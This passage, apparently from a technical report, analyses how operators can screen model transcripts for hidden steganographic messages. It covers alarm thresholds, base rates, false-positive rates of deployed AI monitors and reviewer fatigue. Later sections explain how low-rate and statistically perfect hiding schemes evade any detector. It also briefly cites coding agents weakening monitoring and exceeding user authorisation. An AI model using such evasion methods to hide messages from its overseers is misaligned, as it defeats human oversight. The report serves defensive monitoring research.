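The bound covers only the carriers for which the operator has measured t. A search for first-letter codes gives no limit on how common messages in token choices are, and no search gives one for a scheme that its detector can't distinguish from clean text. To estimate how many models hide messages, the operator also has to count models rather than transcripts. A million transcripts from 20 fine-tuned models are a sample of only 20 models. Even if the screen would certainly have exposed any model that hides messages, finding none shows only that fewer than about 14% of models from that source do so.

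### Estimating the base rate from the number of alarms

An operator might hope to skip the checking and work backwards from the number of alarms. The alarm rate combines the real and the false alarms:

alarm rate = b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

Solving for b gives a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen correction:

b = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

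If the alarm rate is 1.02%, the false-positive rate is 1.00% and the detection rate is 50%, the estimated base rate is 0.02% divided by 49%, or about 1 in 2,450. If the true false-positive rate is 1.05%, the formula gives a negative base rate, which is impossible and in practice means there is no evidence of any messages. If it is 0.95%, the estimate is about 1 in 700.

Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 independent clean texts, and measuring it to within 0.02 points takes about 950,000. If the base rate were 1 in 100,000, hidden messages would add only about five alarms per million texts. The operator would need about 1.6 billion clean texts to measure the false-positive rate to within five per million, and the measured alarm rate also has sampling error.

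A wrong detection rate also causes errors. If real senders use codes that the detector catches only 5% of the time, the same alarms imply a base rate of 1 in 200. For the messages in capital letters, the formula would divide by zero, because GPT-5-mini flagged them as often as clean answers.

The eBay search shows how far wrong the correction can go when the clean sample doesn't match the traffic. Provos and Honeyman had tested Stegdetect on about 1,500 clean photographs from a digital camera and got no false alarms. With a false-positive rate of zero and the detection rates from the same camera, the 15,000 JPHide alarms would imply about 18,000 to 38,000 hidden messages. Sampling error can't explain the mistake, because even a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, the highest consistent with no false alarms in 1,500 photographs, would leave an estimate of at least 13,000.

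If all 15,000 alarms had been real and a quarter of the passwords guessable, Stegbreak should have opened about 3,750 images. It opened none, so nearly all of the alarms were probably false. Provos and Honeyman noted that many pictures on the internet were of much lower quality than their test photographs, and that drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds could mislead the detector.

A difference in alarm rates between two populations has the same weakness. After the search moved from eBay to the discussion network Usenet, Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of a million images, according to LinuxSecurity's *Investigation of USENET Images for Steganography Detection Techniques*. That is more than twice the share it flagged on eBay. Usenet may have had more hidden messages, but a different mix of pictures could also explain the higher rate.

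The correction is far more reliable where hidden messages are common. If a detector with the same error rates flagged 40% of the answers from one fine-tuned model, the formula would give about 80% as the share containing hidden messages. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-positive rate would change that estimate by 0.02 percentage points. The operator would still have to check that ordinary fine-tuning had not raised the detector's false-positive rate on that model's answers.

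## Setting an alarm threshold for millions of transcripts

The operator must set the threshold before screening begins, often knowing little more about the base rate than an upper bound. Axelsson analyzed the same problem for programs that look for intruders on computer networks.

### Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a single security officer, who probably has other duties too. The computers write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what each user and program did) a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of break-ins on SunOS machines. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, and Bayes' rule gives:

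precision = 0.00002 × t / (0.00002 × t + 0.99998 × f)

Here t is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions, so the base rate stays the same. The formula gives these results:

| False-positive rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision if t = 100% | Precision if t = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
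| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 or lower. Improving the detection rate matters much less. In the last row, catching every intrusion instead of 70% of them adds only about 8 percentage points to precision.

At 1 in 10,000, the officer would face only ten false alarms a day and could probably check them all. Axelsson objected that an officer who kept finding false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied instead on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

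The longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), acknowledges that the assumed intrusion frequencies are subjective. If there were one intrusion a week instead of two a day, precision in the bottom right cell would fall from 58% to about 9%.

The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being scored. If the detector scored single records at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day instead of one. The officer would still have at most two intrusions to find, however many of their records the detector flagged, so only about one in six investigations would find anything. The same choice applies to screening model text, where the unit can be a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation.

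Axelsson also acknowledges that a single detection rate doesn't show differences between kinds of intrusion. And someone using a stolen account may leave traces in far more than ten records, so the officer could combine evidence before raising an alarm.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 is therefore specific to Axelsson's hypothetical site. But his advice to judge false alarms against the expected number of real cases, rather than the number of records screened, also applies to other screens.

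### A limit from reading time and a limit from precision

Suppose a screen covers N transcripts a day and the review team can read R alarms a day. The number of alarms is N × (b × t + (1 − b) × f), where b is the base rate. If real alarms make up a small part of the team's workload, this gives a reading limit:

f ≤ R / N (approximately)

The operator may also want at least a share v of the alarms to be real. Solving Bayes' rule for f gives a precision limit:

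f ≤ t × b × (1 − v) / (v × (1 − b))

Take 10 million transcripts a day, a base rate of 1 in a million and a detection rate of 50%. (All three are assumptions.) Ten transcripts a day then contain a hidden message, and the detector flags five of them:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
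| 0.002% | 200 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 0.00005% (5 in 10 million) | 5 | 5 | 50% |

A team that can read about 200 alarms a day needs a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. At that rate, about one alarm in 40 will be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate has to be 40 times lower. Showing that a detector meets this lower rate would take about 6 million independent clean texts without a single alarm, compared with 150,000 for the 0.002% rate.

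Higher volume affects the two limits differently. With a billion transcripts a day, false and real alarms would both rise a hundredfold, so precision would not change. But the detector would raise 500 real alarms a day, more than the team could read even if there were no false ones. The approximation R/N no longer holds at that volume, and no threshold lets the team read every real alarm.

The table also overstates the benefit of a stricter threshold, because it keeps the detection rate at 50% throughout. A real detector catches fewer messages as its threshold rises. Suppose the scores of clean and stego texts follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector catches 50% of messages at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would then catch 22% at a rate of 0.1%, about 4% at 0.002% and 0.5% at 0.00005%. At 0.002%, which produces 200 false alarms a day, it would find one message roughly every three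 days. At 0.00005%, which produces five false alarms a day, it would find one about every three weeks, and precision would be 1% instead of 50%. To reach 50% in practice, the operator needs a detector that separates the two kinds of text much better, or further tests on the transcripts it flags.

Even so, raising the threshold is better than keeping it low and reading a random sample of the alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this detector would raise about 100,000 alarms a day, and a team that read 200 of them at random would find a real hidden message about once every 100 days. Instead of using a fixed threshold, the team could read the 200 highest-scoring transcripts each day. That keeps the workload constant, but a change in the model's style could fill the list with harmless text, and the operator would not see the rise in alarms that a fixed threshold would produce.

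### What a false alarm costs

How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after each one. An alarm might add a line to a log, start a second automatic test, send the transcript to an analyst, block the answer before anyone receives it or, in some systems, rewrite the answer automatically. An unnecessary log entry does almost no harm, but a wrongly blocked answer can ruin a customer's work.

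Let C_false be the cost of an alarm on a clean transcript and C_miss the extra loss from letting a hidden message through. The expected cost per transcript is:

cost = b × (1 − t) × C_miss + (1 − b) × f × C_false

The operator minimises this cost by raising an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio of the transcript's score exceeds a cutoff:

cutoff = (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b

This is the likelihood ratio of the exact score, not the average over all alarms.

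To see how far the cutoff can move, suppose that a missed message costs $10,000 and that each response would prevent the whole loss:

| Response to an alarm | Cost on a clean transcript | Cutoff if b is 1 in a million | Cutoff if b is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automatic test | $0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Review by an analyst | $10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Blocking an agent's task | $100 | 10,000 | 10 |

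At the lower base rate, the second test is worth running on any transcript that looks even slightly more like stego text than clean text, but an analyst should see only transcripts whose scores are at least 1,000 times more probable for stego text than for clean text. At the higher base rate, the operator should run the second test on almost every transcript.

Assuming that each response prevents the whole loss overstates the benefit. A log entry prevents nothing until someone uses it, and an analyst may read the transcript days after the message has reached its recipient. A second test that misses half of the messages prevents at most half of the loss, so its cutoff at least doubles.

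The cost of a miss is also hard to estimate, because the message could be a harmless joke or a stolen password. But for rare messages, the rule doesn't need separate values for b and C_miss, only their product, which is the expected loss per transcript. In the example, this is one cent at the lower base rate. An operator who can't estimate the two numbers separately can estimate how much it would be worth paying per transcript to remove the risk entirely. If the resulting cutoff produces more alarms than the team can read, the team's reading capacity sets the cutoff instead.

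Google DeepMind weighted errors in this way when setting thresholds for activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state as input instead of its text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. False alarms had a weight of 50 on ordinary requests but only 2 on harmless questions about cybersecurity, where occasional mistakes seemed acceptable. Missed attacks had a weight of 5.

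These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate doesn't mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack. If one request in a million were an attack, these weights would be right for an operator who thought a missed attack was 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 were an attack, the factor would be about 100.

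### Lower thresholds for riskier traffic

The cost rule sets a lower cutoff where hidden messages are more common or a miss does more harm, so using one threshold for all traffic wastes some of the reviewers' time. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million daily transcripts come from fine-tuned models of unknown origin, and that these contain five of the day's ten hidden messages. With a single threshold, the bell-curve detector would catch about 0.4 real messages a day at 200 false alarms. With thresholds set by the cost rule, about 194 of the 200 false alarms would come from the fine-tuned models and 6 from everything else, and the detector would catch about 1.5 messages a day, nearly four times as many.

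This gain depends on the operator being right about where the messages are. The detector would catch 29% of messages from the fine-tuned models but only 0.6% of those in ordinary traffic, so a sender who learned of the policy would move to ordinary traffic. Clean transcripts from the fine-tuned models would also be over 3,000 times as likely to raise an alarm as other clean transcripts, which burdens customers who did nothing wrong. A safer policy would reserve part of the reading time for ordinary traffic, though it would catch fewer messages if the operator's guess is correct.

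Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests similarly vary with the risk. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company runs classifiers on every request, and its response to an alarm depends on whether the request concerns cybersecurity, biology, the development of language models or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic is also working on using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives.

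Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, had especially strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* attributes this to the danger of missing a harmful request, since without safeguards the model can hack as well as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public. The usual response to an alarm was fairly mild, with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering instead. Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*.

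A filter that triggers less than 5% of the time on average can still trigger often for people whose subject sets it off. The writer at Understanding AI triggered a switch by asking "What is protein?", and an immunologist quoted by IlSoftware.it set off the protections with standard cancer terminology. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions fell from 93% to 56% in testing affected by the safeguards.

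### Alarm rates of deployed monitors

Nobody has published the false-positive rate of a hidden-message screen on live traffic. Monitors for other kinds of harm show what rates companies can achieve and tolerate, although the published figures measure different things.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) tested them on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) describe a two-stage system that uses less compute. An activation probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the decision combines both scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial that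 ended on 1 January 2026. The trial was a shadow deployment, meaning the system made decisions on live traffic without acting on them.

The 0.05% figure counts every flag, whether or not the request was dangerous, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but the precision could be almost anything. The drop from 0.38% also overstates the improvement, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. If each of ten queries in a conversation had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.5% of conversations would contain one. Cunningham and colleagues also give a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which suggests that most of the drop did not come from the new design.

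Their results also show that the same threshold can flag a different share of live traffic than of test data. They set the thresholds of two earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused less than that, 0.073% and 0.038%, but the rate could also have come out higher.

The type of traffic had a larger effect on the false positive rates of the probes for Gemini. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. It missed 8.6% of short, plain attacks. Another probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short requests but 82% of ordinary requests with very long contexts. These rates come from test sets, though Kramár and colleagues say their findings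 informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic also monitors the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 by the company's own staff. A second pass, in which the classifier reasons before deciding, reduced this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

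A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be too high if every alarm ended the agent's session, because a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and asks a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, so after an isolated false alarm the agent only has to try again.

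A higher false-positive rate is acceptable in a monitor that blocks nothing. In a system called self-assessment, Claude judges each conversation right after answering and marks suspicious ones for later review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the system's false-positive rate as 1%. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These two percentages are not true detection rates, because they leave out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

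For comparison, the last column applies each rate to 10 million items of whatever kind the monitor counts:

| Monitor | What the rate counts | Rate | What an alarm does | Alarms per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | Extra refusals per conversation | 0.38% | Refuses to answer | 38,000 |
| Newer classifiers, probe only | All traffic passed on | 5.5% | Starts a second check | 550,000 |
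| Newer classifiers, both stages | All queries flagged | 0.05% | Refuses to answer (in the trial, only recorded) | 5,000 |
| Selected Gemini probe | Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | Nothing (test set) | 70,000 |
| Claude Code, fast filter | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | Starts a second check | 850,000 |
| Claude Code, both stages | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | Makes the agent retry | 40,000 |
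| Claude self-assessment | Reported false-positive rate | 1% | Marks for later review | 100,000 |

Even the lowest rate in the table is 25 times higher than a team reading 200 alarms a day could handle at this volume. Most of these systems can tolerate such rates because software handles the alarms. Software could also handle the early stages of a hidden-message screen, but an operator who wants a person to examine every final alarm needs a far lower rate.

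Some monitors have an easier task because the behaviour they look for is more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Claude Opus 5 to judge 8,600 coding sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol to check every case that Opus 5 rated severe. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained severe attempts by the agent to weaken monitoring or review without permission. If that figure is about right, a detector that catches 50% of these cases with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 50%. With the same two rates, its precision for hidden messages that occur in 1 in a million transcripts would be 0.005%.

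### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

The reading limit assumes that analysts read the last alarm as attentively as the first. Axelsson doubted this, and a large experiment with Claude Code now gives his doubt some support. Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they don't approve everything.

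In an experiment that tested attention more directly, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well at every session length.

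The fall from 17% to 5% fits Axelsson's prediction, but there are other possible explanations. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. They were also in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automatic classifier the default. Security analysts whose job is to examine alarms would probably do better than programmers who want to get on with a task.

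If analysts performed only as well as these testers, they would recognise fewer than one of the five real alarms in a queue of 205, and the effective detection rate would fall from 50% to about 7%. Lowering the threshold to catch more messages could backfire, because the extra false alarms might make analysts miss more of the real ones.

An operator can measure this by planting transcripts with known messages in the queue and counting how many the analysts recognise at the start and at the end of a shift. Ten planted transcripts a day would also raise the share of alarms that contain a message from 2.4% to about 7%. If the catch rate falls during the day, the team's real capacity is lower than the number of alarms it can click through, and R in the reading limit should be lower too.

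## How low-rate channels stay under the threshold

The bell-curve detector in the earlier examples lost most of its detection rate as the threshold rose. A better detector would lose less, but a hidden message that changes only a few word choices leaves little evidence in the text. For any given way of hiding a message, information theory limits how well any possible detector can perform.

### The most that any test can catch

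The limit depends on the divergence between stego and clean text. Sullivan and Koller used divergence to measure drift from human language, and here it measures how far hidden messages shift the probabilities of texts:

D(stego ‖ clean) = sum over texts x of stego(x) × ln( stego(x) / clean(x) )

In this formula, stego(x) is the probability of text x when the sender hides a message, and clean(x) is its probability otherwise. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, so divergence is the average of its logarithm over stego texts. Divergence is measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a hidden message by about 2.7.

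Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the monitor's task as a choice between two hypotheses and used divergence to limit how well any monitor can do. However complicated a detector is, it turns each text into one of two outcomes, alarm or no alarm. Processing a text can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between the outcomes is at most the divergence between the texts:

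t × ln(t / f) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t) / (1 − f)) ≤ D(stego ‖ clean)

Here t is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The left side is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. To catch half of the stego texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector needs a divergence of at least 1.61 nats. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it needs at least 5.06 nats, and each further tenfold cut in that rate adds about 1.15 nats to the minimum.

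Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, a dissertation on hiding messages in images, gives the bound with clean text first, as D(clean ‖ stego). Both versions are valid but have different uses. With clean text first, catching half of the messages needs only about 0.64 nats at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.69 nats at 1 in 100,000, so the requirement barely changes between the two rates. This version is useful for a detector that never raises a false alarm, which must miss at least a share e^(−D) of the messages, or about 90% if D is 0.1 nats.

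### Four synonyms in one answer

Suppose a model chooses the commoner of two synonyms 70% of the time, and a hidden message makes it 50%. Call each place where the model makes such a choice a slot. Assume also that the slots are independent and that the operator knows the 70% figure exactly, which makes the operator's task as easy as possible. Each slot then adds:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats

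That multiplies the odds of a hidden message by about 1.09. If 1 in 100,000 texts contains a message, a typical stego text would need about 132 slots to bring the odds to even.

Most answers have far fewer. With four slots the divergence is 0.35 nats, and Cachin's bound allows a detection rate of at most 17% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best possible test does considerably worse than that. It flags the texts with the highest likelihood ratios, which here means the texts with the most uses of the rarer synonym. The chance of k such uses in four slots comes from the binomial formula:

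chance of k = (ways to choose k slots out of 4) × p^k × (1 − p)^(4 − k)

The probability p of the rarer synonym is 0.3 in clean text and 0.5 in stego text, which gives:

| Uses of the rarer synonym | Clean texts | Stego texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81% | 6.25% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.56% | 25.00% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 26.46% | 37.50% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 41.16% | 25.00% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 24.01% | 6.25% | 0.3 |

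Flagging every text with four uses produces a false-positive rate of 0.81%. To reach exactly 1%, the test also flags a random 2.5% of the texts with three uses, which account for the remaining 0.19 percentage points:

detection rate = 6.25% + (0.19 / 7.56) × 25% ≈ 6.9%

So the best test misses about 93% of the messages. Its alarms are also weak evidence. Even a text with four uses out of four has a likelihood ratio of 7.7, which would raise the probability of a message from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 13,000. To keep its false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000, a detector could flag only about one in 800 of the texts with four uses, chosen at random, and would catch 0.008% of the messages.

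These numbers are for an invented pair of synonyms, but the number of slots is realistic. The synonym messages that Dimgba and Williams's detector failed to distinguish from clean text held one to four bits.

More slots help, though slowly:

| Slots | Divergence (nats) | Bound on detection at 1% false positives | Best test at 1% | Best test at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 7% | 1.7% | 0.002% |
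| 4 | 0.35 | 17% | 6.9% | 0.008% |
| 19 | 1.66 | 51% | 31% | 0.7% |
| 31 | 2.70 | 72% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 59 | 5.14 | No limit | 80% | 15% |
| 105 | 9.15 | No limit | 97% | 51% |

Reaching 5.06 nats takes at least 59 slots, so with fewer than that no test can catch half of the messages at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With 59 slots, the best test catches only 15%, and it needs 105 to catch half. The bound can prove that a detection target is impossible, but to find out whether a target is achievable, an operator has to calculate how many messages the best test would catch or run a real test.

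The bound is exact in some cases. If the model chose the more common of two synonyms 99% of the time and a hidden message lowered that to 50%, a single slot would add 1.61 nats. Flagging every text with the rarer word would catch half of the messages at a 1% false-positive rate, the most the bound allows. A choice the model already makes evenly adds no divergence, so a sender could put one random-looking bit there without changing the statistics. If the model's split were 55/45, such a bit would add only 0.005 nats, and it would take 322 of these slots to reach 1.61.

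### The square root law

A sender can also hide a message in a long text by using only some of the slots. Suppose the sender replaces the model's choice with a message bit in a share β of the slots, chosen at random, and leaves the others alone. The rarer synonym then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.2β. For small β, the divergence over n slots is approximately:

D ≈ n × (0.2β)² / (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.095 × n × β²

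Halving the share of slots used therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter. To stay below 1.61 nats, the sender can use at most about 4.12 × √n slots, where the number of slots used is β × n. That is about 41 slots in 100, 411 in 10,000 and 4,117 in a million. Each time the text gets 100 times longer, the message can get only ten times longer, so the share of slots used falls from 41% to 4.1% and then to 0.41%.

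Using m slots adds about 0.2m uses of the rarer synonym. In clean text, the number of uses varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.46 × √n. As long as m grows no faster than √n, the extra uses don't grow relative to this chance variation, so the best test does no better on a long text than on a short one.

A limit of 1.61 nats is still risky for the sender, since the best test would catch about 30% of the messages at a false-positive rate of 1%. To keep the detection rate at 2%, the sender could use about 6 slots in 100, or 62 in 10,000. The number of usable slots grows with the square root of the total, and the level of risk the sender accepts changes only the multiplier.

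A sender who keeps β fixed eventually gets caught. With β at 10%, the divergence passes 1.61 nats after about 1,700 slots, and the best test catches half of the messages at about 2,800 slots. At four slots per answer, 2,800 slots take about 700 answers, so the operator would have to combine evidence from many texts.

The law depends on the operator not knowing which slots the sender used. Anyone who knew the 411 slots could ignore the other 9,589 and find nearly 36 nats of evidence, enough for almost certain detection. In Filler's model, the sender and receiver choose the positions with a secret key they agreed on beforehand.

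### How researchers proved it, and for what kind of text

In 1996, Ross Anderson suspected that the rate at which a sender can safely hide data might fall towards zero as the monitor saw more material. Andrew Ker later proved that the amount a sender can hide in a batch of independent images grows with the square root of the number of images. Filler extended the result to sources in which each element depends on the one before it. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) claim that the square-root result originated in their own 2005 paper.

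Filler proves the law by comparing how fast β shrinks with 1/√n. If β shrinks faster, the divergence tends to zero and every test becomes useless. If it shrinks more slowly, a simple test that counts symbols can make both of its error rates as small as the monitor likes, given enough text. If it shrinks at the same rate, the risk approaches a constant.

The proof for dependent elements makes three assumptions:

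- The sender changes each element independently of the other changes.
- Each element of the clean source depends only on the previous one, and any element can follow any other.
- The hidden message changes the distribution at least slightly.

The proof also assumes that the monitor knows the clean distribution completely, although Filler argues that the law holds whenever the monitor can build a detector that does better than chance.

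Language breaks the second assumption, because a word can depend on something written pages earlier. The evidence that the law holds despite such dependencies comes from images rather than text, though pixels also depend on each other in complicated ways. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) measured detectability with four detection methods and found close agreement with the law. Filler reproduces one of the experiments, in which the researchers looked for the largest message that kept a detector's error rate fixed as images got bigger. The message size grew as the image size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the error rate. The law predicts an exponent of 0.5, and proportional growth would give 1. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated the experiments with newer hiding and detection methods on two large image collections,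 and the law still appeared to hold.

Vlasov also found support for a slightly faster rate, √n × log n. Filler explains that the extra factor arises because the choice of which elements to change can itself carry information. Replacing 411 slots in 10,000 with random bits changes only about 206 words, because about half the random bits already match the text. Those 206 words can be chosen in so many ways that the choice could in principle carry about 1,400 bits instead of 411, with the same divergence. The share of slots that a sender can safely use still falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

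A smooth image can hide much less than a textured one of the same size, so *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) calls the square root law unusable as it stands. Texts differ in the same way. A hundred choices with 55/45 odds can hide far more than a hundred with 90/10 odds, so an operator can't work out a safe capacity from the number of words in a transcript. But Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, considers the law a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

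### Monitors that use the wrong test or the wrong clean text

The square root law assumes that the monitor uses a good test. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argue that the amount a sender can hide depends on the detector as much as on the medium. Their example is a detector that flags a string of 0s and 1s if more than half of the digits are 1s. Of the 16 possible strings of four digits, 11 pass. At any length at least half of the strings pass, so a sender who knows the rule can fit almost as many bits into a string as if there were no detector. The capacity grows in proportion to length because the sender only has to satisfy one known rule, not imitate clean strings.

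A language model used as a judge can also miss hidden messages. GPT-5-mini couldn't tell answers with messages hidden in capital letters from clean ones, so a longer message of that kind would not necessarily have been riskier for the sender.

Uncertainty about what clean text looks like can also break the square root law. The clearest results concern radio, where a sender hides a transmission in background noise. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) prove that the hidden message can grow only with the square root of the transmission time if everyone knows the noise level, but in proportion to the time if everyone knows only a range for it. They advise taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt" because it depends on assumptions about what a realistic sender and monitor can do.

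A monitor can sometimes remove this uncertainty. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes later work in which the monitor listens over many periods and estimates the noise from the quiet ones, which restores the square root limit. The sender can exceed the limit again if a third party transmits noise and randomly changes its power from one period to the next, because the monitor can no longer use the quiet periods to work out the noise level while a message is being sent. Sobers and colleagues prove that the message length can then grow in proportion to the transmission time, even against the best possible detector.

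For text, suppose the model's preference for the more common synonym varies between 60% and 80% across prompts, and the operator doesn't know the preference for a given prompt. A message in 10% of the slots would lower a 70% preference to 68%, which is within the normal range however long the text is. The sender could then use 1,000 slots in 10,000 instead of 411. An operator who averaged over many prompts might still notice the lower mean, like the monitor who listens to the quiet periods. If the mix of prompts changed from day to day, that comparison would fail too.

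An operator with the model's weights has an advantage because they can compute the expected probability for each slot from its context. Their remaining uncertainty comes from the same differences in hardware, settings and instructions that caused false alarms in the tests of token probabilities.

### Messages that leave no statistical trace

The law does not apply if the sender can choose words with exactly the probabilities they have in clean text. In the example, the words would depend on the message, but over all possible messages the more common synonym would still appear 70% of the time, in the same combinations with other words as in clean text. The divergence is then zero, so by Cachin's bound the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. A screen that flags 1% of clean texts will also flag 1% of stego texts, so a flag is not evidence of a message.

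The capacity then grows in proportion to the length of the text. Filler gives the limit as the entropy of the clean source, which is 0.88 bits per slot for a 70/30 choice. A text with 100 slots can hold about 88 bits, and one with 10,000 slots can hold about 8,800. At fixed risk, the crude method holds only 41 and 411 bits, because it stores a full bit in each slot it uses but can use only a small share of the slots in a long text.

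Perfect security need not reduce capacity by much, or at all. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* studies senders who may alter a given object only up to a limit. In one of its cases, where the symbols are binary and the number of changes is capped, requiring zero divergence does not reduce capacity.

The literature has two main definitions of a secure scheme:

- In Cachin's definition, a scheme is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. The guarantee holds against a monitor with unlimited computing power.
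- In the definition by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, a scheme is secure if stego and clean text are computationally indistinguishable. No test that runs in a feasible time can then achieve a detection rate more than negligibly different from its false-positive rate.

The second definition is weaker, but it is enough against real monitors. Hopper and colleagues prove that schemes meeting it exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on such functions. The proof doesn't guarantee a practical scheme for a particular model, but it means an operator can't expect a better text classifier to solve the problem in general.

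Publications disagree about how much the sender must know. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) states that perfect security is possible only if the sender knows the clean distribution. But *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents a perfectly secure scheme for a sender who knows only how far back each symbol depends on earlier ones, and the scheme's capacity approaches the entropy of the source as the blocks of text get longer. This exception works for simple sources but helps little with natural language, where the dependence has no short, known limit. For model text, the practical way to know the clean distribution is to have the model and its exact settings.

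According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, the two parties can also do without a shared secret if the message already consists of independent random bits. An ordinary sentence doesn't meet that condition, and if the sender hid one without encrypting it, a monitor who knew the method could extract and read it. Encryption makes the message look random, and in most designs the two parties share the key. Che and colleagues note that in many steganographic protocols this key is about as long as the message. Computational security allows a much shorter key, because a program can stretch it into a long sequence that looks random to any feasible test.

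In radio, a sender can also do without a key if the monitor gets a noisier signal than the receiver does. An operator who screens transcripts sees the same text as the receiver, so the receiver has to know something that the operator doesn't.

### Whether a model could do this alone

A program that controls how a model's tokens are drawn can come very close to meeting these conditions. STEALTH is an example, and Fleshman's detectors did no better on its messages than on honest text. A model acting alone would have to meet the same conditions without such a program.

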